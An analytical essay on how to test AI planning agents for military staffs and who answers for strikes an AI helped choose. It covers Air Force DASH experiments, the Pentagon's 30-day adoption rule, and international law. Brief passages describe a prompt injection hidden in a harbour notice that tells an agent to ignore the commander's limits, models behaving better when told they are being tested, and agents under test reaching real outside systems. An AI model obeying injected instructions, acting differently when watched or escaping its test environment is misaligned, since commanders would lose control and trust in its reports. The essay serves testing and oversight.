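The best public evidence on AI tools for commanders comes from US Air Force experiments in which officers and software planned the same simulated battles. The software drafted plans in seconds, and in one experiment the best tool's plans were sound twice as often as the officers'. But no published account of these experiments describes an enemy who adapted to the plans. More testing would help, but the Pentagon wants new models in service within 30 days of their release, which leaves time for thousands of simulated runs but at most a few dozen exercises with people.

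### Why an agent is harder to test than a classifier

A classifier sorts inputs into categories. One on the island's escort ships might label each radar contact as a tanker, a warship or a fishing boat. Testers can show it 10,000 contacts whose identity they know and count the wrong labels. The test changes nothing at sea, and its result holds as long as the program and the kinds of contact stay the same.

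An agent that plans a convoy works through a chain of steps, from looking up the tides to drafting the orders. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and one wrong step spoils the plan, a 20-step plan will be sound 82% of the time (0.99 to the power of 20) and a 50-step plan 61% of the time. If the agent noticed and corrected half of its mistakes, the figure for the 20-step plan would rise to about 90%. Testers cannot work out the true figure by testing each step separately, because one mistake can cause others. For example, an agent that misreads the tide table will plan every later step for the wrong hour.

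An agent's actions also change what it sees next. If it sends the tankers through the northern channel, the blockaders may move north, and the next day's reports will show it. A recording of an old battle is therefore a poor test, because it does not contain the enemy's response to a move nobody made. Testers need a simulator, or people, to supply that response.

Developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may fail at something the old one did reliably. Elbaum and Panter found that a short added instruction can also change a model's behaviour. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) argues that such changes make one-time testing obsolete for systems that stay in use for years. A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and data that was tested.

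### From single tasks to live use

It makes sense to start with the tests that need the fewest resources, because they can reveal basic errors, such as misreading a tide table, before forty officers are brought together to try out the agent.

Testers can begin with a few hundred single tasks that have known answers, such as whether a loaded tanker can cross the harbour bar at 4 a.m., to find out which skills an agent lacks. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark, HalluLens, on which leading models invented answers to roughly 27 to 85% of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, and so should a tool that looks up facts in a human-checked database.

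The agent can then run a whole operation in a simulation. It might manage the island's convoys for 20 days while the testers count the tankers lost and the orders that broke the commander's limits. These runs show whether small errors build up, but the simulator's errors and omissions also affect the results.

Next, testers can attack the agent through its inputs. They might forge a tanker's position, cut off the tide database, or hide a sentence in a harbour notice that tells the agent to ignore the commander's limits. Security researchers call the last trick prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

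A staff exercise tests the officers as well as the software. Testers can plant known errors in the agent's plans and count how many the officers catch in the time they would have in a war. Suppose 3% of the plans are wrong, but the officers have seen so many good ones that they catch only a tenth of the errors. Then 2.7% of all plans are wrong and go unnoticed. With a second agent that gets 6% of its plans wrong, the figure would be only 2% if the agent kept the officers alert enough to catch two-thirds of the errors. A test of the software alone would favour the first agent, even though the officers would miss more of its bad plans.

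The last stage of testing is limited live use. At first the agent can read real reports and write plans that nobody carries out, so the staff can compare them with their own. It can then take over tasks that people can easily reverse, such as booking fuel deliveries. Live use exposes the agent to problems that a test designer might not think of, such as late reports, broken connections and misspelt ship names, but in peacetime it cannot show how an enemy would respond.

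Testers have to isolate the test environment because AI agents under test reached real outside systems several times in 2026. The convoy agent, for example, sends orders through a message system. During a test, it should use a copy of that system that delivers messages only to simulated ships, has no internet connection, and uses passwords that work nowhere else. The network should enforce these limits, outside the agent's control. Telling the agent to stay inside the test is not enough, because the test is partly meant to find out whether it obeys instructions.

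Isolation makes a test less realistic. The copied harbour database may be tidier than the real one, and a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Chupilkin's models behaved better when told they were being tested.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the agent completes every simulated convoy in a test without a serious failure. The commander wants to know how high its failure rate could still be. If the agent fails with probability *p* in each run, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. We can find the value of *p* at which this chance is 5% by taking logarithms:

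*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* runs without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because an agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing them all. Testers need about 3,000 runs without a failure to show, at that confidence level, that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs.

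Even that rate may be too high, because a staff that receives 200 recommendations a day would get a bad one about every five days. If one run in the test fails, the testers need about 4,700 runs in total to claim the same rate. If the developers fix the fault, the testers have to start the count again, because the old runs tested a different agent.

Simulation is fast enough to test an agent thousands of times. If one convoy takes ten minutes to simulate, 50 computers can do 3,000 runs in ten hours. Exercises with people take too long for this, since fitting 3,000 into 30 days would mean holding 100 a day. A staff that held 30 exercises without a failure could claim only that the failure rate was below about 10%.

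The runs must also be independent and resemble the cases the agent will meet in service. Testers who repeat ten scenarios 300 times each get 3,000 runs, but the runs are not independent. If the agent nearly always fails in some kinds of situation and nearly always succeeds in the rest, the repeats add little evidence. Even if it succeeded in all ten scenarios, chosen at random, it could still fail in about a quarter of all situations.

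Someone must also decide what counts as a failure. A convoy can lose two tankers despite a good plan, or arrive safely despite a bad one because the blockaders happened to be refuelling. If a language model scores the runs, its mistakes also affect the number of failures recorded.

### An enemy who looks for the weakness

The limit of 3/*n* does not hold against an enemy who can choose the situations the agent faces. Suppose a pattern of false radar contacts makes the agent send the convoy into a minefield, and this pattern turns up by chance once in 10,000 runs. A test of 3,000 runs has a 74% chance of missing it. The testers would then report, correctly, that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs. But an enemy who discovers the pattern can produce it for every convoy, and the failure rate in war could approach 100%.

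Searching for an agent's weaknesses as an enemy would, with a red team or an algorithm that adds one attack at a time, is more efficient than adding random test runs. The enemy needs only one weakness and may find a rare one that the random runs missed. If a skilled team with full access to the agent finds nothing in a month, that is evidence that an attack is hard to find. It does not establish a failure rate, because another team might have succeeded on the first day.

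The enemy may also be able to practise attacking these agents. A military that builds its agents on commercial models soon after their public release is using much the same models that anyone can buy. The enemy would not have the staff's instructions or data, but it could run thousands of attacks on its own version and keep those that work.

Developers can also limit the damage from a successful attack. A simple program outside the agent could reject any route through a charted minefield, whatever the agent's reasons for choosing it. Testers can check such a program far more thoroughly than a language model. But the program would not stop the enemy from tricking the agent into a bad route that avoids charted minefields.

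### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, is a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. Software developers work alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and build tools for one part of the battle managers' job at a time. Four companies and a military team took part in the first experiment, and six companies and a military team took part in each of the second and third.

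| | DASH 1, April 2025 | DASH 2, summer 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | Which actions are possible against a target or other object | Which weapon to use against a target | How to combine forces in a complete course of action |
| **Time, people alone** | Not published | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| **Time, with AI** | One-seventh of the time without it | About 8 seconds | Under a minute |
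| **Options** | Three times as many valid ones | 10 against 3, or 30 times as many | Several routes for each plan |
| **Quality** | Errors on par with people's | Accuracy on par with people's | Best tool 97% workable, people 48% |

In DASH 1, the battle managers worked through a scenario without the tools and then faced similar ones with them (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice, though practice alone is unlikely to have made them seven times as fast. Having half of the teams start with the tools would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the tools.

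The accounts of DASH 2 differ on the number of options. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), gives the figure of 30 times as many. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, who took part, recalls ten options against three, but he may have been thinking of a single problem.

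Claude also said that some of the machine's options were unworkable. One, for instance, paired an infrared-guided weapon with a target under cloud. He expected people to keep checking the results for the foreseeable future, but that may be hard at the speed the software works. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes for one problem. The software would have to rank its options, and the staff would then depend on the ranking as well as the options.

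Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in DASH 3, the best tool's courses of action were workable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the people. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the battle managers under stress and given them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting warship. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which some people forgot or misremembered. The company with the best tool had reworked all the spreadsheets and text beforehand so that its software could use them.

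Ohlund's comparison also matches the best of several tools with the people's overall performance. If seven equally good tools each submitted 30 plans, and each plan had an 80% chance of being sound, the highest of the seven scores would average about 90% by luck alone. A gap of 49 points is probably too wide for luck to explain, but testing the winning tool again on new problems would give a fairer figure.

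The Air Force, which wants these tools but does not sell them, scored the plans in DASH 3 itself. In DASH 2, the data was collected by the 711th Human Performance Wing, an Air Force unit that helped run the experiment. The DASH 3 scores reflect whether a plan looked workable. Nobody reports playing the plans out against an opponent, and a plan that reviewers rate as valid may also be the one an enemy expects. People added the effects of weather by hand because the simulation could not fully include them.

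Drafting a course of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that forces can carry out. If all 13 steps took two hours, cutting this one from 19 minutes to one minute would shorten the process by 15%. If software did each of the 13 steps with 97% accuracy and nobody corrected its mistakes, only about two-thirds of the plans would have no errors. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

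In May 2026 the Air Force began testing several steps together in an experiment called MASH. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) describes how three tools by different developers worked in sequence, each using the previous one's output. One captain said his team could now finish five or six taskings in 50 minutes to an hour, the time a single tasking had taken a week earlier. Analysis was still under way, and the early findings Ohlund mentioned were about speed and the number of options.

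The battle managers in MASH also acted as the expert evaluators. According to *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), the developers sat directly behind them and changed the tools in response to their comments. This is a good way to improve software but a weaker way to judge it, because people who have spent two weeks shaping a tool know its quirks and want it to succeed. A better test would use a new crew and problems the developers had not seen.

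### WarMatrix and Thunderforge

WarMatrix is the Air Force's software for running wargames. It connects players to simulations, including the AFSIM combat simulation that GenWar also uses, and records decisions and results. The service first used it in a full wargame at GE 26, which ended on 27 March 2026 in Alexandria, Virginia. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* reports that more than 150 people took part over two weeks and completed more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of the imagined war. Simulations informed the adjudication, but human judgment remained central to it.

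The Air Force called the game an initial test of the concept and published no scores. Its slide deck, *WarMatrix*, claims that more than 150 users demonstrated a 70 to 80% cut in the time needed to develop wargames and operational plans, but does not explain how this was measured. The slides put the traditional time for a wargame at 12 to 18 months, so a cut of that size would reduce it to about two and a half to five and a half months. That would be valuable for a military with little time to prepare, but it does not show whether the resulting plans are better.

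GE 26 had senior role players, but the Air Force does not say whether any of them played an enemy who tried to exploit the software. The programme's roadmap lists "User vs AI" as a future item. Until players have faced an AI opponent many times, WarMatrix is better regarded as a testing environment than as a proven agent.

Thunderforge is closer to a staff assistant. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale AI a contract to build a prototype, with software from Anduril and a language model from Microsoft (DefenseScoop, 2025). The first users were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Several agents examine a war plan in parallel, each from the viewpoint of a different kind of force, and point out weaknesses the planners may have missed.

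The Indo-Pacific command tested parts of the system in June 2025. A month earlier, Defense One (2025) reported that the test was planned for the command's annual Pacific Sentry exercise, in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. The scores and the simulated enemy's behaviour are not public. IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* gives no performance figures, but the programme's leader, Goodman, acknowledged that a language model might produce a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia.

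A map would expose that mistake at once, but it is harder to notice that a plan allows six hours to unload a tanker that needs ten. Testers could give Thunderforge 20 old plans with known flaws like this and count how many of the flaws it found. They would also have to count false alarms, because a staff that has to read 200 warnings to find ten real flaws may stop reading. The results would matter even more if the system works as Scale AI intends, with officers supervising the agents' output instead of managing each process themselves.

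### Thirty days to put a new model into service

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" force. Three of its seven leading projects concern agents or simulation. Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Enterprise Agents is meant to find ways to build and deploy agents quickly and securely for the department's everyday business. Ender's Foundry is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation and share lessons among simulations, developers and operations. It could supply the thousands of runs needed to show that an agent's failure rate is low.

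The strategy requires the Pentagon's AI office to have the latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. It also sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement not set by statute, including many of the department's own testing rules. Officials are to judge AI projects largely by how much people use them and by their effect on missions. Usage is a poor measure of quality for a tool that officers may trust too much, because it would also be high among staff who accept every recommendation without checking.

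The board cannot waive duties that Congress has written into law, such as the yearly report of the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing (DOT&E). DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) appeared in March 2026 and covers the fiscal year that ended the previous September. On a 30-day schedule, the models in use at the end of that year could have been out of date long before the report came out.

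The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, repeats the call for speed but gives testing more attention. Assurance is one of its four pillars, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. It asks for standard methods of testing AI within 120 days, which meant by 3 October, and for plans for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. (It also orders an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.)

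The memorandum defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", which a long series of clean runs can measure. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including some the system's designers did not intend. An enemy will try to create those unintended circumstances, so a standard method that measured only reliability would omit much of what a commander needs to know.

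A clause about contracts may help testing as much as the new methods do. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Otherwise a developer could update a model after it was tested, and the staff would be relying on test results for a version they were no longer using.

Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no funds to it. The first objection is only partly right, because the memorandum makes specific officials, including the secretary of war and the director of national intelligence, responsible for the test methods. The objection about funding is stronger, because the testers' workload may grow. On 1 May the Pentagon had increased the number of companies whose models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight. If each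 company released three new models a year, testers would have a new one to assess about every two weeks.

The January strategy required each leading project to hold a first demonstration with its intended users within six months, by early July. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the department had missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. The strategy's plan to learn quickly from tests depends on holding them, though one missed deadline does not prove that the projects are failing. Outsiders cannot tell whether technical faults or ordinary delays were to blame.

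### Is it riskier to wait or to hurry?

The Pentagon's strategy argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system does what its users intend. The argument is strong when the current model is also faulty. If a staff receives 200 recommendations a day, and 2% of the current model's are bad compared with 1% of the new one's, each month of delay results in 60 extra bad recommendations. Field use can also improve a tool quickly. In DASH 2, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

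Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, add that the traditional staff is itself a danger because it is too slow for a war in which software acts in milliseconds, and because a large headquarters is vulnerable to Chinese cyber and missile attacks. They recommend smaller staffs that use AI agents but keep officers who can check the agents' recommendations and take over if the network fails. The Pentagon's AI office funded their study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which builds Thunderforge. These ties are a reason to test their claim independently, although a large headquarters would be an easy target regardless of their interests.

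Kane and Chaudhry, who wrote after the US military had used a language model to help select targets in Iran, also want faster adoption and think many of the old barriers deserved to go. They argue for evaluation partly because it would speed adoption. If nobody has found out where a model fails, officers will discover its failures in use, stop trusting it and work around it. In earlier trials of AI assistants in fighter jets, at least one pilot switched the assistant off because he was convinced it would endanger him.

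The two sides disagree mainly about which failures matter. The calculation of 60 bad recommendations counts all errors equally and assumes they occur at a steady rate. Under those assumptions, a better average justifies an early switch. But an error that the enemy can trigger at will may not appear in the average until the day it affects every convoy. The case for a 30-day switch is therefore strong for tasks that no enemy can easily reach, such as summarising a training manual, but much weaker for an agent that reads intercepted messages and recommends where to send ships.

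The strategy's technical rules would permit a compromise because they require designs in which programmers can replace one component without rebuilding the rest. A staff could give a new model low-risk work within 30 days and keep the last fully tested model for decisions about force. If the new model failed, the staff could switch back.

The Pentagon may instead do more of its testing in combat. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) reports that he suggested testing weapons on battlefields whenever feasible. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Turse that the command was designed to avoid the oversight that autonomous systems badly need. Combat supplies the adapting enemy that the Air Force's published experiments lack. But each failure can harm soldiers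 and civilians, and each use gives the enemy a chance to study the weapon. The number of trials is also small, and even thirty uses without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

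## Who answers for a decision that an AI system helped to make?

People and governments answer for a military decision that an AI system helped to make, because no court can punish software. A mistaken strike can end an officer's career and oblige a state to pay compensation, but it rarely leads to a criminal conviction, since most war crimes require intent. People disagree about whether the officer who formally made the decision is the right person to blame. The rules written for autonomous weapons may not settle that disagreement, because they may not cover software that only recommends a target.

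### Four minutes and the wrong building

Suppose the navy blockading the island has put missile crews ashore on an islet near the convoy route. At 2 a.m. an AI agent on the defending staff recommends a strike on the islet's old customs house, which it identifies with 97% confidence as the crews' command post. It based the identification on radio intercepts from the same street and an eight-week-old building register, which predates a clinic's move into the customs house three weeks ago.

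The colonel on duty reads the agent's summary, looks at an old aerial photograph and approves the strike after four minutes, without opening the list of sources. The missile kills eleven patients and nurses. The convoy was still 40 minutes from coming within range of the enemy's missiles, and a drone could have reached the building in ten.

The general who brought the agent into service had read in a test report that the agent misidentified 3% of buildings, mostly where the register was out of date, but nobody had told the colonel.

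Four kinds of accountability could follow:

| Kind | Who answers, and to whom | Usual ground | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | An individual, to a court | A crime, with the state of mind it requires | Prison |
| Disciplinary | A member of the armed forces, to superiors | A breach of orders, rules or professional standards | Reprimand, loss of command |
| State | A government, to other states | A breach of international law by its forces | Apology, compensation |
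| Political | Ministers and senior commanders, to parliament and voters | No fixed standard | Resignation, new laws |

### The duty to verify

The main treaty on how armies may attack is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which dates from 1977 and binds more than 170 states. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the same rules as customary law. Article 57 sets duties for "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage, and must call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military.

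The colonel decided on this attack, so he had the duty to verify. Officers who planned it share the duty, but the agent cannot, because the treaty binds people and states. Many governments take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time. The colonel had 40 minutes and a drone nearby, so he would struggle to show that he did everything feasible. If enemy missiles had been about to hit the convoy, the same four minutes might have been enough.

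Article 57 sets no minimum level of confidence either, and the agent's 97% was less reassuring than it looked. Suppose that buildings with old register entries made up a tenth of the test cases but accounted for five-sixths of the errors. The agent would then have been wrong about 25% of those buildings (2.5% of all cases, divided by 10%). An officer who knew this and the age of the entry would have had an obvious reason to send the drone.

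### Is a careless mistake a crime?

The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian buildings. Under Article 30 a crime normally requires intent and knowledge, and under Article 32 a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked them. The colonel believed he was attacking a command post, so he would probably be acquitted, however carelessly he had formed that belief. The court would also need jurisdiction to try him, and the United States, Russia, China and Israel are not members.

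Recklessness is a harder case. Suppose the colonel had known that one in four such recommendations was wrong and approved the strike anyway. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the *Galić* case (2003) that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, though negligence could not. The International Criminal Court has generally required the accused to be virtually certain of the result, and a 25% chance falls far short of that.

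National law can cover less serious faults. American military law, for instance, makes negligent dereliction of duty an offence. Armed forces can also discipline an officer without a trial.

A case that involved no AI agent shows that one of these kinds of accountability can exist without the others. In October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a Taliban-held building. US Central Command's investigation found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but it did not call the attack a war crime, because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary penalties, and none faced criminal charges. The United States paid families $6,000 for each death as a condolence, not as legal compensation.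 Armies therefore already deal with mistakes in many of the ways that people fear AI will bring about.

### The general's share

Article 87 of the Protocol requires states to make commanders prevent and report breaches by the people under their command, and ensure that those people know their obligations. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve a superior of penal or disciplinary responsibility if he knew of it or "had information which should have enabled" him to conclude that it was coming, and did not do what he feasibly could to stop it.

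The general could tell from the test report's 3% error rate that some targets would be wrong, but not that his officers would approve strikes without checking them. The case against him would be much stronger if the agent's logs had also shown colonels routinely approving recommendations without opening the sources. Keeping and reading such logs therefore exposes a general to blame as well as helping him prevent mistakes.

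Article 28 of the Rome Statute appears stricter, since it covers a military commander who "should have known" that his forces were committing or about to commit crimes. He must also have failed to control them properly and to take reasonable measures. But his forces must have committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction. If the colonel lacked intent, he committed no such crime, and the general cannot be guilty of failing to stop it. Treating the agent as one of the general's subordinates would not help the prosecutor, because software cannot form a criminal intent either.

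### The agent's legal review and the state's liability

Article 36 of the Protocol applies earlier, when a state studies, develops or acquires "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The better reading is probably that a tool for choosing targets, such as a program that reads intercepts and ranks buildings, changes the method of attack and so needs this review. But the text does not settle the point, and a government might say that such a program is office software and needs no review.

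A serious review would have checked whether the agent could tell a clinic from a command post with the data the staff actually had. That might have exposed the old register. The review would also need repeating when a new model or data source changed the agent's behaviour, which could be every few weeks on the Pentagon's current schedule. Article 36 doesn't oblige states to publish their reviews, so outsiders seldom know whether one took place.

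The state's position is simpler. Article 91 makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do and liable, "if the case demands", to pay compensation for violations. The island's government could not avoid responsibility by blaming the colonel, the software or the company that wrote it. But it would owe no compensation under this rule if there had been no violation. If the colonel had sent the drone and its pictures had shown armed men carrying radios into the building, he might have killed the same eleven people without a violation, because he might have done everything feasible.

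### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He assumed that we can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control its behaviour. He then argued that neither the builders nor the operators of a machine can fully do this if it keeps changing its own rules as it learns. It follows that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harms such machines cause.

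Most language models don't learn in this way while in use, so a staff agent fits the second premise only loosely. But its behaviour still comes from training rather than from rules that somebody wrote, and no test covers all of it.

Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
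2. The programmers are not responsible for an autonomous weapon's choices if they disclosed its limits, because it acts in ways they did not determine.
3. The commander is not responsible either, because the weapon chooses its own targets and his orders do not fix which ones.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

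The third premise does not apply to the colonel, because he saw this target and approved it. An agent that only recommends targets therefore seems to leave no gap in responsibility. But if he could not have found the error in the time he had, his signature is poor evidence that he controlled the decision, and Sparrow's worry that no one can fairly be held responsible returns in another form.

Militaries usually reply that commanders answer for the choice to deploy the agent. An artillery officer cannot foresee where each shell will land, yet answers for firing into a town. Likewise, if the general expects the agent to recommend 1,000 strikes, he can foresee that about 30 will target the wrong building, though not which ones. He could prevent up to 25 of those mistakes by requiring a drone to look at every building with an old register entry. If he read the report and did not require this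 check, he is surely to blame.

Sparrow considered this reply and thought it became unfair as machines gained autonomy. His objection is weak when the general was shown the error rate, but stronger when no reasonable test would have found the failure, for example if an enemy discovered a pattern of false signals that worked against the agent after it entered service. The reply also doesn't establish criminal liability, because a general may deserve blame for accepting 30 wrong buildings without having committed any crime under the Rome Statute.

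### Who pays, and who takes the blame?

In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof proposes that states answer for serious violations of the law of war that their autonomous weapons cause, even if nobody acted wilfully or recklessly. She compares these weapons to the dangerous machinery of the industrial revolution, which led courts to develop modern accident law. In a 2022 article, she proposes that states also pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks. The clinic's patients could then claim compensation without proving what the colonel should have noticed.

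Liability without fault would also give a government a reason to pay for drones and up-to-date registers, though the strength of that reason depends on how much it would owe for each death. At the Kunduz rate, eleven deaths would cost $66,000, which is less than the price of many guided missiles. A bigger obstacle is getting states to agree to the scheme and to a body that could enforce it, since those with the most to pay have little incentive to agree. Families could also receive compensation and still not learn, for example, who knew about the register.

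Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite mistake, blaming someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) takes its title from the front ends of cars, which collapse to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest operator may take the blame and so protect the technology and the institution behind it. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both focused on operator error, although the automation had helped to confuse the crews.

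The colonel could easily become a crumple zone. He signed, and his name is in the log, but several people decided over many months to buy the agent, to keep the test report from duty officers and to let the register go out of date. Elish's argument is not a defense for him here, however, because he had 40 minutes, a drone and a list of sources one click away. Without them, punishing him would do little except hide the general's decisions. Investigators should therefore establish what he could have found out and whether he was free to refuse before they consider what he approved.

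### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on the subject. Its central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over any use of force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the first version to November 2012.

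The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the talks in Geneva, the US government called it a flexible term, since no single level of judgment suits every situation. For example, a ship's defences may have to fire at a salvo of missiles without human approval, while there is usually time to deliberate before attacking a building. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted of the 2012 version. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

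The directive's requirements around the phrase are more concrete. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or request further instructions. Operators need an interface they can readily understand and training in the weapon's limits. Under the directive, a commander thus exercises judgment largely in advance, by deciding where, when and against what to use a weapon whose behaviour he understands.

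An autonomous weapon is defined as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. The review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, or to supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

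Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it has applied the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

### Software that only recommends

The directive may not cover the colonel's agent, which is a program on a headquarters computer and does not fire weapons. The text excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems".

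The boundary is not that clear. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that use autonomy to identify possible targets and bring them to an operator's attention. The same code could therefore fall under the directive if the Pentagon bought it as part of a missile battery, but not if the Pentagon bought it as planning software. The Pentagon's dictionary also defines a weapon system broadly enough to include equipment and services related to the weapon, so a lawyer could argue that the agent is part of the missile system it helps to aim.

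Winning that argument might change little. Because the colonel approves each target, the combination would probably count as semi-autonomous and not need the senior review, though the rules on testing and training would still apply. Even that classification is open to question, because the directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, and the agent identified the customs house while the colonel only agreed to it.

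Several people called for firmer definitions in 2026. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the existing definitions should be updated because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further by proposing to treat the chain of software that leads from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would clearly bring the colonel's agent under the rules, but it might also cover maps, translation tools and weather models, so the definition would need a test of how directly a program's output leads to an attack.

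In a letter to the secretary of defense on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He listed the recommendations separately, which suggests that he didn't want to rely on the directive to cover them.

### A revision ordered in 2026

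Gallego was responding to the presidential memorandum of 5 June, in which the White House gave the secretary of war 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year. The deadline fell on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

The Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine, in a version approved in April, looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. That resembles a human on the loop more than a human in the loop. The doctrine also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply any. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions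 and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The official's statement can be true and still be consistent with the doctrine, since the quoted passage is about future systems. If the military adopts such systems, however, there may be no officer's approval for an investigator to examine.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's national security AI memo gets right and leaves unresolved* observes that the memorandum leaves accountability for AI with the military chain of command rather than an outside regulator. The memorandum's accountability clause names commanders and agency heads, but the duties it lists concern censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, and it does not mention mistaken strikes.

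That leaves Congress as the main outside check. A Senate committee has approved rules on autonomous weapons and military AI as part of the annual defence bill, while the House committee's version mostly defers to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Senate committee's rules may not become law. Even without them, a committee could demand the test reports and logs behind a particular strike. Political accountability depends on that kind of information, because voters need to know about a decision to judge it.

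### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules ahead of the treaty's November 2026 review conference, but not on whether the rules should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

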